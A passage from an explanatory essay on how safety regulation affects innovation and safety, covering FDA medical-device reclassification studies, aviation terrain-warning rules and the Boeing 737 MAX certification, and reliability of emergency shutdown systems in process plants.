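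| Reported deaths | 0.08 | +0.9 (0.5) | 0.21 | −0.4 (0.2) |
| Reported life-threatening events | 0.07 | +0.7 (0.6) | 0.07 | −0.7 (0.3) |

Moving a device from Class III to Class II increased patents and device submissions by 140 to 337 percent, depending on the comparison group. After the change, a new firm entered a typical device type about once every two years, compared with about once every 14 years before. Device submissions rose by about 850 percent among the least experienced firms and by about 50 percent among the most experienced. Patents also received more citations and had a higher estimated market value.

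The effects of moving from Class II to Class I were smaller. Patents rose by about 60 percent, but this increase was not statistically significant against the preferred comparison group. The number of new firms patenting rose by 72 percent.

Prices of medical procedures that used the devices did not clearly change after the devices moved to Class II. Rogers reports that prices fell 32 percent after a move to Class I, but his estimate is in logarithms and corresponds to a fall of about 27 percent. The estimate also depends on how devices are matched to procedures. The fall was about 13 percent when Rogers used matches made by human medical coders instead of a language model.

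The safety results need more careful interpretation. Rogers states in the abstract that severe adverse events do not increase, and their combined count did not rise significantly after devices moved from Class III to Class II ("down-regulation"). But reported hospitalisations rose by about three a year from a very low base, and this increase was significant against all three comparison groups under an alternative statistical method. Rogers's slides for a conference talk include the heading "Down-Regulation May Decrease Product Safety".

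Reports of hospitalisation could have risen because more patients used the devices, even if each use was as safe as before or safer. Rogers could not adjust for this because too few Class III devices matched a procedure in the insurance data. His results are therefore strong evidence that the stricter rules held back new products, but they do not establish that relaxing those rules was harmless.

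After devices moved from Class II to Class I, reports of severe harm fell relative to the comparison groups. Rogers estimates that hospitalisations were 61 to 71 percent lower than they would otherwise have been. The share of device types with at least one new patent mentioning safety in a given year also roughly doubled, from about 5 percent. These findings are closer to Thierer's prediction, because they suggest that manufacturers did more safety work after a requirement was removed.

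### Whether liability explains the improvement

Rogers explains the improvement with a model in which a regulated firm does exactly as much safety work as the FDA requires. Compliance protects the firm from lawsuits, and customers cannot see how safe its device is, so extra work earns it nothing. When the requirement and the protection are both removed, the firm chooses its own level of safety and pays damages if the device injures someone. It then does more safety work than before if the old requirement was low enough. In the earlier spending model, this corresponds to removing a low minimum while increasing the share of harm that the firm bears.

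If this explanation is right, large and small companies should respond differently. A company with $5 million in assets cannot pay a $100 million judgment, and bankruptcy protects it from most of the loss, so it has less reason to prevent the worst accidents. Rogers found that the probability of a safety-related patent rose by more than 150 percent among the largest firms, while small firms responded less and had smaller reductions in severe events. He suggests requiring small manufacturers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers have a reason to check their safety.

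In a later round of reclassification, in 2015, the FDA moved more than 200 device types from Class II to Class I. Most had already lost their protection from lawsuits, so the change removed the 510(k) requirement without affecting liability much. The number of new firms patenting nearly doubled within two years, but Rogers found no significant change in severe events, and recalls did not change noticeably for up to eight years.

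The 2015 result suggests that 510(k) review was neither making these devices much safer nor preventing manufacturers from improving them. It supports Rogers's view that the earlier improvement came from liability. It also counts against an explanation in Marginal Revolution's *FDA Deregulation Increases Safety and Innovation and Reduces Prices* (2022), a blog post responding to his research. According to the post, manufacturers avoid the latest technology because it could make a new device too different from the older one to pass the equivalence test. This may happen with some devices, but if removing that obstacle were the main reason for the earlier improvement, safety should also have improved after 2015.

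The timing of *Lohr* complicates the liability explanation, however. In that 1996 decision, the Supreme Court weakened Class II devices' protection from lawsuits. The first large round of moves to Class I came the same year, and the second came two years later. Devices that stayed in Class II also lost much of their protection, so comparing the reclassified devices with them may reveal little about liability. A comparison with devices that were always in Class I cannot easily separate the effect of reclassification from the effect of the court's decision.

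Rogers also found that the change in safety after reclassification depended on how long a type of device had been on the market. Older types tended to become safer, probably because manufacturers and regulators already understood how they failed. He estimated that a move to Class II stops increasing the share of severe events once a type has been on the market for about 30 years. For a move to Class I, the estimate is about 63 years.

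These ages are rough guides at best. When Rogers used the number of severe events instead of their share of all reports, the relationship with age was marginally significant for moves to Class II and not significant for moves to Class I. An AI model also supplied many of the introduction dates, and in a check, its dates had a correlation of 0.76 with dates Rogers had found by hand.

### How the findings changed between versions

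Several of Rogers's results changed as he revised the study and used different data:

| Result | February 2023 | November 2023 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure prices after Class III to II | 40% fall | No measurable change | No measurable change |
| New firms after Class III to II | Tenfold increase | Tenfold increase | 600% increase |
| New firms after Class II to I | 200% increase | 200% increase | 72% increase |
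| Patent quality after Class II to I | Tenfold improvement | Tenfold improvement | 87% more citations, not significant against the preferred group |

The first version's figure of a 40 percent price fall came from the claims data of one university hospital system. The later versions used a much larger national database.

The policy conclusions also became more cautious. In the February 2023 version, Rogers wrote that litigation could prevent harm more effectively than regulation while promoting innovation. He estimated that keeping current devices in Class II could forgo benefits of up to $55 billion a year. By November, he had raised the figure to $132 billion. The December 2025 version instead recommends moving selected mature devices, and estimates a benefit of roughly $53 million a year for each type. The finding that patents and new firms increased after moves to Class II remained through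 all these revisions, so it is the most dependable part of the study.

### Problems with the safety data

In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, Matthew Fiedler, a health economist at the Brookings Institution, raised a serious objection to an earlier version of the paper. He pointed out that the FDA's database expanded at about the same time as many of the agency's reclassifications of devices to Class I. The database included reports from hospitals and other facilities from 1991, from distributors and volunteers from 1993, and from manufacturers only from 1996.

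Reclassified devices had an average of 0.14 reported hospitalisations a year before they moved to Class I, so the number could not have fallen by the estimated 1.8. The estimate means that reports rose much less for these devices than for the comparison group. That could happen even if reclassification made no device safer, if manufacturers of the comparison devices had more old problems to report once the database expanded.

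Fiedler added that similar trends before reclassification are not very reassuring when both groups had almost no reports. He suggested looking only at types of reports that the database had collected consistently.

Rogers later did a version of this check. Severe events also fell in reports from sources other than manufacturers, and they fell similarly in manufacturers' reports alone, though with more uncertainty. For 15 types of device he could match to medical procedures, the fall remained after he adjusted for how often doctors used them. He also found about half as many recalls among reclassified devices in the long run, but the recall data begin in 2000, so they cannot show whether the two groups had similar recall rates before 1996. These checks make it less likely that the whole improvement came from changes in reporting, but its size remains uncertain.

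The FDA's method of choosing devices creates another problem. For the 1996 round, it ranked Class II devices partly by past injuries. Its exact formula was not public, so Rogers approximated the injury part as

score = 0.38 × deaths + 0.30 × serious injuries + 0.12 × less serious injuries

with each figure being an annual average. Low-scoring devices were better candidates for Class I. In 1998 the FDA also required that a device have no reported deaths in previous years and that its safety characteristics be well understood.

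A device chosen because it has caused few injuries may continue to cause few injuries under lighter rules. Rogers accepts that his results apply to lower-risk devices within each class and may not hold for a device picked at random. Fiedler thought the results for moves from Class III were unlikely to generalise because the FDA had selected devices very different from the rest of the class. He also asked why the FDA had put the comparison devices and the reclassified ones in different classes to begin with if they were so similar.

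The reclassified types were also well established, so the study does not show how manufacturers would have tested the first version of a new device without premarket approval. An independent test could be most valuable for those first versions.

### Testing, approval delays and the cost of liability

Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, studied this more directly by comparing the United States with the European Union, where the requirements for new devices were less strict. Their data included monthly prices and quantities of stents, small tubes that hold arteries open, at individual hospitals. Testing delays new products and makes them more expensive to introduce, but it also shows doctors which ones work.

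Grennan and Town found evidence that doctors learned something valuable from the stricter American tests. They then used an economic model to estimate how much testing would produce the greatest total benefit. The American requirements were statistically indistinguishable from that level, while the European Union could have gained from more testing. Monitoring products after sale could have increased the benefits further.

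This result is compatible with Rogers's, because a clinical trial reveals more about a new stent than about a type of hospital bed that has been in use for decades. The result also suggests a benefit that the earlier competition models left uncertain. If buyers cannot judge quality themselves, a required test can help them recognise a better product and so give its manufacturer more reason to develop it.

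The approval process can still discourage companies from being first. Stern (2016), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first company to seek approval for a new kind of device waited 34 percent longer than the companies that followed, a difference of 7.2 months. A company with a safer but unfamiliar design could therefore wait longer for approval than rivals who copy it. Stern also found that approval times fell when the FDA published objective guidelines, so regulators may be able to reduce the extra wait for the first company without lowering the safety requirement.

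Liability can also discourage innovation. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, examined a sudden increase in the legal risk facing American companies that supplied polymers for medical implants. Innovation in implants fell sharply, even though the added risk fell on the suppliers, whose own patenting did not change significantly. A supplier for whom implants are a minor market may stop selling to implant makers rather than risk a large lawsuit.

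In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2026) later studied lawsuits against leading device manufacturers. They found that both the sued companies and others making the same category of device introduced fewer new products. The decline did not spread to other categories, and patenting did not slow. Litigation also appeared to lead firms to develop safer devices, which supports Rogers's explanation of why safety improved. Fewer launches may be acceptable if the missing products were unsafe, but patients are worse off if lawsuits also keep useful devices off the market.

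### The FDA's voluntary quality programme

The FDA has also tried to directly encourage companies to exceed its minimum requirements. In a 2011 review, the agency concluded that complying with its rules did not by itself ensure good products, and that focusing on compliance could distract companies from improving quality. In response, it launched an initiative called the Case for Quality.

Under the initiative's voluntary programme, outside appraisers assess how well a manufacturer's working practices support quality, and the company uses the results to decide what to improve. The appraisal is meant to measure the organisation's capability rather than its compliance with rules. In return, the FDA can skip some routine inspections and simplify its review of certain manufacturing changes. A company that improves its practices may therefore save time and money that compliance alone would not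 save.

Improvements among participants would not show how much the programme had achieved, because companies choose to join, and those most willing to open their factories to outside appraisers may already have good quality systems or plans to improve them. A fair test would compare participants with similar companies that wanted to join but had to wait.

In 2018 the FDA reported that compliance had improved as it inspected more device manufacturers. This suggests that enforcement can raise standards at companies that would otherwise fall below the legal minimum. The finding is consistent with the 2011 review, because a factory can correct every violation an inspector finds without making a better device. Other changes over the same years could also explain the improvement, so studies that assign inspections at random provide stronger evidence.

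## Aviation: required equipment and the cost of changing a certified design

Rogers studied a regulator that relaxed its requirements for established products, but aviation has a well-documented case of a regulator tightening its requirements. In 1974 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required airlines to install a device that warns pilots when they are about to hit the ground, and in 2000 it began to require a better one. Many airlines had already bought the better device by then, so the first requirement had not stopped the technology from improving. But the FAA must also approve changes to a certified aircraft, and the cost of approval can discourage improvements that no rule requires.

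### The first ground-warning rule

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into a mountain or the sea without realising they are near it. Investigators call this controlled flight into terrain. On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The aircraft had no ground-proximity warning system. According to *Breaking the Chain*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, only a few airlines had begun installing such systems voluntarily by the early 1970s. The FAA made them compulsory for large airliners later in December 1974.

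The system used a radar altimeter, which measures the distance to the ground directly below the aircraft. A computer tracked that distance and sounded an alarm if it was shrinking dangerously. This worked reasonably well over gradually rising ground, but the radar could not detect a cliff or steep ridge ahead. Warnings came a few seconds to about 30 seconds before impact. The system was also less sensitive once the crew lowered the wheels and flaps, because a landing aircraft is supposed to be close to the ground. Early versions gave so many false alarms that some crews ignored them.

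The FAA at first left out smaller turboprops (propeller aircraft with turbine engines) because experts thought their pilots could recover more easily. Accident investigations showed otherwise, and in 1992 the agency extended the requirement to all turbine-powered commuter aircraft with ten or more passenger seats. AlliedSignal, which made the equipment, estimated that the risk of these accidents then fell by a factor of 20 to 30 among the turboprops covered. The company had an interest in a high figure, but even a much smaller reduction would mean the rule had added protection that operators had not bought voluntarily.

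Some evidence also suggests that airlines did no more than the law required. The FAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning System* (2000), which set out the later rule, notes that many airliners still carried older warning systems with frequent false alarms, although improved versions had been available for some time. It also cites a government study of airline accidents from 1986 to 1995, which found six jet crashes that the newest technology would have prevented. The current version of the older, legally required system would not have been enough in four of them, which implies that it would probably have prevented the other two.

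### Airlines buy a better system

In the 1990s Don Bateman, the engineer behind the original system, led development of an enhanced version. It compares the aircraft's position with a digital map of the world's terrain, so it can warn of a mountain before the radar detects it. In many aircraft it also shows the terrain on a screen. Lopez, a reporter for Flight International, gave the typical warning time as one minute, compared with 15 seconds for the basic system.

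A crash in December 1995 showed why the extra time mattered. American Airlines Flight 965 was approaching Cali, Colombia, at night when its crew selected the wrong navigation beacon, and the autopilot turned the aircraft towards the mountains. According to the FAA's *American Airlines Flight 965, N651AA*, the required warning system worked normally but sounded only 13 seconds before impact. The pilots reacted at once but left the speed brakes extended, and the aircraft struck about 100 feet below the top of a ridge. Four of the 163 people on board survived. Investigators could not establish whether retracting the brakes would have prevented the crash.

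American then joined British Airways and United in testing the enhanced system. Fitzsimmons, also writing for Flight International, reported that Cali had made the matter more urgent for the airline. In September 1996, American signed a $20 million contract to equip 635 aircraft, as FlightGlobal reported. This was almost two years before the FAA formally proposed a new requirement.

Later purchases are harder to describe as voluntary, since some airlines may have bought the system early only because they expected to have to buy it eventually. In late 1997, the main airline trade association prepared a programme to install the system across its members' fleets. Lopez reported that the programme anticipated an FAA rule, which the agency's new head had already told industry officials about. The Transportation Secretary said the programme would start up to a year sooner than if the government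 had acted alone, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. airlines get jump on ground proximity warning rule*.

By mid-1999, 3,338 of the 6,907 aircraft in the main category of US airline operations had the new system or had one on order. The share was about 59 percent for jets and 11 percent for turboprops. The largest airlines had strong reasons to install it without a rule, since a crash could cost them an expensive aircraft, large damages and many future bookings. In terms of the earlier spending model, they expected to bear a large share of the harm. Smaller operators lagged far behind. When a pilots' group suggested relying on voluntary adoption in private aircraft, the FAA replied that many owners do not act unless they have to.

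### Raising the requirement

The 2000 rule required the improved technology in new turbine aircraft with six or more passenger seats from March 2002, and in existing ones by March 2005. For the main airline category, it applied regardless of seat count. The FAA estimated that, for airlines in this category, the rule would bring $494 million in benefits and cost $151 million. Both figures exclude voluntary purchases, since those aircraft would have had the system anyway.

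Three features of the rule probably helped to keep the technology improving:

- **It did not name a product.** AlliedSignal was the only manufacturer when the FAA began work on the rule. The agency used the broader term "terrain awareness and warning system" because it expected other companies to develop equipment that met the same standard.
- **It set two levels.** Most private aircraft and the smallest charter aircraft could use simpler equipment, which saved private operators well over $200 million.
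- **It created a larger market.** After the FAA published its proposal in 1998, several other manufacturers developed systems. AlliedSignal cut its prices and introduced smaller, cheaper models for older aircraft.

The lower prices suggest that a requirement does not necessarily end competition. Airlines now had to have terrain warning, but manufacturers could still compete to sell it. However, they competed mainly on price and ease of installation, and the FAA document does not show that they competed to give pilots better warnings than the standard required.

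A possible next step is a system that automatically steers the aircraft away from the ground. Young (2025), in *80 Years of Aviation Safety*, written for the Flight Safety Foundation, reports that American fighter aircraft have had this technology for more than a decade and that the US Air Force's research laboratory credits it with saving at least 12 pilots. Young suggests that airliners could eventually adopt something similar. An automatic system is harder to justify once warnings have prevented most accidents, so slow adoption in airliners would not prove that the rule had delayed it.

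### What the accident figures show

AOPA compared the rate of these accidents among large Western-built jets before the first rule and around the time the enhanced system arrived:

| Region | 1965–1974 | 1995–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| North America and western Europe | 1 in 830,000 flights | 1 in 91 million flights |
| Rest of the world | 1 in 1 million flights | 1 in 1.6 million flights |

The risk in North America and western Europe fell by a factor of about 110. Flight International's *North America and western Europe's accidents fall* reported a similar figure from a study by Bateman, who attributed part of the improvement to compulsory terrain warning systems in those regions. The article puts the risk elsewhere at one in 16 million flights, a tenth of AOPA's figure, but also calls that risk stagnant, which fits AOPA's figure better.

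The enhanced system cannot explain most of the fall, because airlines only began to install it widely around 1997 and few aircraft had it for much of the second period. The original system and other changes must have already lowered the rate a great deal. The rate of one in 91 million is also based on very few accidents, so one more crash would change it substantially.

After TWA 514, the FAA also set up an incident reporting system and clarified the rules for approaching airports, and air traffic controllers received their own computer alarm for aircraft flying too low. Porter and Loomis (1981), in *An Investigation of Reports of Controlled Flight Toward Terrain (CFTT)*, tried to establish how much the two alarms had helped. They examined 258 relevant reports from pilots and controllers and found 18 serious incidents in which one of the alarms first prompted the recovery. In six of these,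 the alarm was apparently the only warning, and a crash would otherwise have been very likely.

This is better evidence than a falling accident rate because it connects the equipment to particular recoveries. But it combines the aircraft system with the controllers' system, and people may be more likely to report an incident in which an alarm saved them. *The performance of warning systems in avoiding controlled-flight-into-terrain (CFIT) accidents* (1982) also credited both systems with a dramatic reduction in accidents, and found no evidence that a false alarm had caused an accident.

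In the 1990s, an international task force organised by the Flight Safety Foundation produced checklists and training material, aiming to halve these accidents within five years. Airlines also taught pilots to work better as a team and monitored data from routine flights, and FlightGlobal lists both among the probable reasons for safer flying. Newer aircraft had better navigation equipment too. Many poorer countries had weaker air traffic control and less money for training as well as older warning systems, so the rest of the world is an imperfect comparison.

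The contrast between regions still suggests that the equipment mattered. In 2015 airlines worldwide had about 0.15 of these accidents per million departures, down from 1.5 in the 1960s, and most happened where terrain warning was not required, according to Aviation Week's *Don Bateman, ‘Father’ Of Terrain Awareness Warning Systems, Dies At 91*. This evidence and the reports of individual recoveries make it very unlikely that the ground-warning rules backfired.

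### A free update that an airline had not installed

Hop Potter of the FAA reported in *Implementation of Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)* (2006) that no US-registered aircraft with the new equipment had flown into terrain, and called it a "stunning success". That record ended in August 2013, when a UPS cargo aircraft hit the ground short of the runway at Birmingham, Alabama, killing both pilots.

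The aircraft had an approved warning system but not the latest software. AIN's *UPS Addresses Lessons Learned from Birmingham Accident* (2014) reported that the update was available free from Airbus and could have sounded a terrain alert 6.5 seconds earlier. FlightGlobal noted that the aircraft would have been about 150 feet higher at that point. Simulator tests suggested that a prompt escape manoeuvre could have kept the aircraft from hitting the ground, but the FAA said it was not clear that the later software would have prevented the accident.

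This is close to what Thierer predicts, because UPS met the requirement but did not install a better version of the software, which was free. The case doesn't show that the requirement caused the omission, since installing free software still takes an airline's time and UPS might have overlooked the update without any rule. One weakness of a fixed equipment standard is that operators can meet it without adopting the manufacturer's later improvements. A rule could instead require operators to review safety updates and record why they rejected any.

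The benefit of better equipment also depends on how crews use it. *Has EGPWS (TAWS) helped lower the flying risk for commercial transport aircraft?* (Bateman, 2015) describes four crashes of aircraft with the enhanced system, including the one at Birmingham. Bateman wrote that in three of them the crew could have avoided the accident by responding to the warnings as trained. Near Jakarta in 2012, a demonstration pilot ignored 38 seconds of warnings and then switched the system off, because he thought its map was wrong.

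### The price of approval in small aircraft

The FAA approves an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate. A company that wants to add equipment later usually needs another approval, often a separate one for each type of aircraft. The company must show that the equipment works and doesn't interfere with anything else. This requirement can prevent dangerous modifications, but it also raises the price of useful ones.

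Approval costs weigh most heavily on equipment for small markets because they are spread over fewer sales. Suppose, using invented figures, that a device costs $1,500 to make and install, approval costs $2 million, and owners will pay up to $2,500. If 10,000 owners buy it, approval adds $200 to the cost of each device, and the manufacturer can make a profit. If only 500 owners want it, approval adds $4,000 per device, and the manufacturer won't develop it. A requirement to install terrain warning partly solved this problem for airliners by guaranteeing thousands of buyers, a guarantee that optional equipment lacks.

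In June 2013, an advisory committee of industry and government representatives argued to the FAA that cheaper approval would bring modern safety equipment into both new small aircraft and the existing fleet. Many of the agency's design standards for small aircraft, known as Part 23, depended on an aircraft's weight and type of engine, on the assumption that light piston aircraft were simple. As the FAA added requirements suited to more complex aircraft, simple ones became more expensive to certify. The committee wanted to double safety while halving the cost of certification. Congress ordered a rewrite of the standards later that year, noting that the average small aircraft in the United States was 40 years old.

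The FAA first made approval easier for one device, the angle-of-attack indicator, which shows how steeply the wing meets the oncoming air. If the angle becomes too steep, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift, which can happen at many speeds. Loss of control was the leading cause of fatal accidents in small aircraft, and the indicator could warn a pilot sooner than the airspeed reading alone. In February 2014, the FAA began to accept a manufacturer's statement that its indicator met an industry standard, instead of requiring the usual, longer approval. The indicator could supplement the required instruments but not replace them.

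In 2016 the FAA extended this approach to other safety equipment that no rule requires, such as displays that warn of nearby traffic. To qualify, the equipment must pose little danger if it fails. A warning device that gives false readings, for example, could lead a pilot into an accident. The condition lets the FAA spend less time on low-risk additions while still examining equipment that could cause a crash, such as an automatic flight control.

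The full rewrite took effect in August 2017. It replaced many detailed design rules with performance rules and sorted aircraft by passenger numbers and speed instead of weight and engine type. Manufacturers can show compliance through industry standards that the FAA has accepted, or propose another method. The FAA also raised some requirements, including protection against accidental loss of control.

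Even the old rules left some room for unusual designs. In 1998 the FAA certified the Cirrus SR20, a small aircraft with a parachute that can lower the whole plane to the ground. The agency accepted the parachute as part of an equivalent to the normal spin-recovery requirement. But Cirrus had to persuade the agency that its alternative was safe enough, and a company that couldn't afford that process might have kept to the familiar design.

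The evidence on outcomes is much weaker than the argument about costs. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, recorded about 1.1 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours in US general aviation in both 2013 and 2019. General aviation covers private and business flying, including helicopters and home-built aircraft, and designs certified under the new rules were a tiny share of it by 2019. The national rate therefore cannot show whether the reform worked. A better test would compare similar aircraft with and without the newly approved equipment, and account for the possibility that cautious pilots are more likely to buy it.

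Home-built aircraft need much less official approval than factory-built ones, and their builders can install cheap modern instruments without the same approvals. But the National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2012 that home-built aircraft made up nearly 10 percent of the US general aviation fleet and had 21 percent of its fatal accidents the previous year. Amateur construction and the difficulty of flying an unfamiliar aircraft explain part of this. The comparison therefore does not show that the instruments are unsafe, but it does suggest that easier access to safety equipment cannot make up for every other protection that certification provides.

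### Why Boeing kept the 737 similar

Approval costs can also affect whether a manufacturer improves an old aircraft or designs a new one. The FAA first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967. Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 in response to the Airbus A320neo, which offered airlines lower fuel costs. Boeing put new engines on the 737 instead of designing a replacement, and the FAA certified the MAX as a change to the existing design.

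The changed-product rule, which the FAA adopted in 2000, determines which requirements apply to such an aircraft. The starting point is that a changed aircraft must meet current requirements. But the manufacturer can keep older ones in three main situations:

1. The FAA does not consider the change significant.
2. The change does not affect the part of the aircraft in question.
3. Meeting the current requirement would add little to safety or would be impractical.

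These exceptions are reasonable, because manufacturers might keep selling the old engine if every new one meant redesigning the doors and seats to current standards. But the exceptions also give companies an incentive to leave other parts of an aircraft unchanged. That incentive grows as the FAA raises its requirements for new designs, because keeping the older design then avoids more of them. As a result, strict rules for new products can keep older products in production longer.

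In 2010 the FAA updated its requirements for cockpit alerts so that a crew facing several failures could see which was most urgent. A completely new aircraft would have had to comply, but Boeing argued that full compliance would be impractical for the MAX, at an estimated cost of more than $10 billion, and the FAA allowed an exception.

Pilot training costs created another incentive to limit differences between versions of an aircraft. Airlines save money if pilots can switch versions without simulator training. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required it. This contract was separate from the changed-product rule, but it gave Boeing a further reason to present new features as minor.

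### How Boeing and the FAA assessed the new flight control

The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward. When the nose was unusually high, they produced extra lift that tended to raise it further. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. Boeing originally intended MCAS for extreme manoeuvres at high speed, but during testing it extended the system to lower speeds and raised the limit on each tail movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

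The FAA's requirements for a system depend on what would happen if it failed. A failure that Boeing classed as "major" was allowed to occur about once in 100,000 flight hours. A "catastrophic" failure must not be expected more than about once in a billion hours, and no single fault may cause it. Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. That classification allowed the software to rely on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

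The National Transportation Safety Board found in September 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had included the unexpected tail movement but not the other effects of a failed sensor. In a real failure, the control column would also shake, several other warnings would go off, and MCAS could push the nose down again after the pilots had corrected it. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed after such a failure in October 2018, as did Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people.

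In September 2020, the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published the results of an 18-month investigation of the MAX. They noted that FAA and Boeing officials had described the aircraft as compliant with FAA requirements. The staff argued that if a compliant design could be involved in two crashes in less than five months, the regulatory system needed repair. They also criticised managers who answered questions about the design's safety by saying it was compliant.

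This supports part of Thierer's case, since a certificate can give false reassurance and Boeing had put considerable effort into fitting the aircraft to the approval process. But the committee's evidence also supports another explanation, that the requirements were adequate and Boeing did not give the FAA the information it needed to apply them. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared this with the FAA. If the agency had classed the failure as catastrophic, its existing rules would have prohibited a design that depended on one sensor.

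Boeing withheld other information too. In 2013, employees discussed how describing MCAS as a new function could increase certification and training requirements. In 2017, the company discovered that an alert for disagreement between the two sensors worked only on MAX aircraft sold with an optional display, which most lacked. Boeing did not tell the FAA until after the first crash. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, it admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, though a jury acquitted the one pilot who stood trial.

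Oversight was also weak. The FAA delegates much of its certification work to the manufacturer's employees, and the committee described cases where these employees failed to pass on concerns. An international panel of regulators reported in October 2019 that nobody at the FAA had complete information about MCAS, partly because Boeing had spread it across several documents. The panel recommended assessing each change by its effect on the whole aircraft.

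A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that certifying the MAX as a new aircraft, rather than under the changed-product rule, would not necessarily have led to closer scrutiny or a safer design. This is plausible for MCAS, which was new and had to meet current safety requirements anyway, but less convincing for the cockpit alerts, where the exception left pilots with an older system.

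Boeing also probably would not have built a safer MAX if it had needed no approval at all. It would have faced the same competition from Airbus and the same demand from airlines for cheap training, without having to convince anyone outside the company that the aircraft was safe. A more credible criticism of regulation is that it made a revised 737 more attractive than a new aircraft, which may have led Boeing to rely on software to make the new engines fit an old design.

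### What Congress changed

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020, mainly addressed information and oversight. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. It gave the FAA more control over the company employees who act on its behalf and barred manufacturers from putting improper pressure on them. It also required the agency to re-examine its assumptions about how quickly pilots respond to failures.

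Other provisions were meant to change what companies do before they apply for approval. The Act required large manufacturers to adopt safety management systems, in which a company looks for hazards in its own work and acts on them. This added a management rule to the existing design and performance rules. The Act also directed the FAA to revise how it evaluates changed products so that the agency considers the combined effect of changes on the whole aircraft.

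Congress was less consistent about cockpit alerts. The Act barred the FAA from certifying large airliners without a modern alerting system after December 2022, even if they were versions of an older design. Boeing had not finished certifying the MAX 7 and MAX 10 by then, and argued that a different alerting system would make them less like the versions pilots already flew. Congress exempted both, but required Boeing to add another source of angle-of-attack information and a way to silence false stall warnings. It also required these improvements on the hundreds of existing MAX aircraft, which the original deadline would not have affected.

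## Process plants: what an emergency shutdown system adds

Terrain warnings supplemented navigation, air traffic control and pilot training, which already kept most aircraft away from mountains. Chemical plants and oil rigs also layer their protections. An emergency shutdown system, one of the last to act, brings a process to a safe stop when its temperature, pressure or another measurement crosses a limit. The safety it adds depends on how reliable it is and how often the earlier protections fail.

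### Layers of protection

Consider a reactor in which two chemicals combine and give off heat. If the heat builds up faster than the cooling water can remove it, the vessel may burst. A plant might protect against this in six layers:

1. The designers choose chemicals and quantities that release less heat.
2. An ordinary control system adjusts the cooling water.
3. An alarm alerts an operator, who can step in.
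4. The emergency shutdown system, which has its own sensors, cuts off the supply of chemicals.
5. A relief valve lets out the pressure, and a tank or wall contains what escapes.
6. Emergency crews limit the harm.

The layers work best when they fail for different reasons. If the control system and the shutdown system read the same temperature sensor, one broken sensor disables both. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation report *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014), a layer should count in a risk calculation only if it is independent of the other layers and of whatever started the problem, it prevents the accident when it works as designed, and its performance can be checked. Operator training is often not independent, because poor training may have started the problem.

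Engineers generally prefer removing a hazard to stopping it late. Their usual order of preference, the hierarchy of controls, starts with a less hazardous process. Passive controls, such as a containment wall, come next and work without detecting anything. Active controls, including shutdown systems, are third, and procedures are last. A chemical that is not in the plant cannot leak, whereas a shutdown system has to detect the problem and act on it, perhaps after years of standing idle. Removing the hazard isn't always possible, though, since an oil well, for example, is useful only because it contains oil.

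Rules can push companies towards the top of this order. In 1992 Norway's offshore safety regulator set out to require remotely operated equipment for handling heavy drill pipe, because workers were being injured handling it. The regulator went ahead despite companies' complaints, and industry then worked with it to develop the technology. The Chemical Safety Board reports that safety improved markedly and that companies adopted the equipment worldwide, but it gives no injury figures.

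### Why an emergency stop is not enough on its own

The international standard *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) covers emergency stops that a person triggers with a single action, such as pressing a button. The stop must be available at all times and override the machine's other functions. It must stay in effect until someone resets it, and resetting it must not restart the machine. The design should let a worker press the button without first thinking through the consequences.

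The standard describes the emergency stop as a "complementary protective measure" and forbids manufacturers to use it as a substitute for safeguards. The ISO (1996) edition likewise called it a backup. A stop button on a saw does little for someone whose hand has already reached the blade, so the saw still needs a guard.

ISO 13850 also exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. A law requiring an emergency stop on every machine would make some manufacturers pay for one that did not make the machine safer.

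### From having a system to having a reliable one

A plant whose shutdown valve had rusted open would still comply with a law that only required it to have a shutdown system. Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission require more. IEC 61508 applies to many industries and IEC 61511 to process plants. Both grade protective systems by safety integrity level, a measure of how likely a system is to fail when something goes wrong and it has to act, an event engineers call a demand.

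Among systems that rarely have to act, a level 1 system fails on between one in ten and one in 100 demands. Each further level, up to level 4, is ten times stricter.

The difficulty is that faults can stay hidden. A stuck valve causes no trouble until the day the plant needs it to close, so the chance of failure depends on how often someone tests it. For a single channel, meaning one chain of sensor, logic and valve, engineers use this approximation:

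probability of failure on demand = dangerous undetected failure rate × test interval / 2

Just after a test, the shutdown system almost certainly works. Just before the next test, the chance of a hidden fault has grown to roughly the failure rate multiplied by the time between tests. The system may be needed at any time in between, so the average chance that it has a hidden fault when needed is about half that.

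Suppose a system develops dangerous hidden faults at a rate of 0.000002 per hour. Testing it every year (8,760 hours) gives a probability of failure of about 0.009, which is within level 2. Testing the same equipment every five years gives about 0.044, which is only level 1. A rule that sets an integrity level therefore covers maintenance as well as purchase, if the regulator checks that the company keeps up the tests.

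The formula assumes that every test finds every fault and that someone repairs each one immediately. If the yearly test instead misses a fifth of the faults, and these stay hidden for the system's 20-year life, the average probability of failure rises from 0.009 to about 0.042. That is nearly as high as it would be with a complete test every five years.

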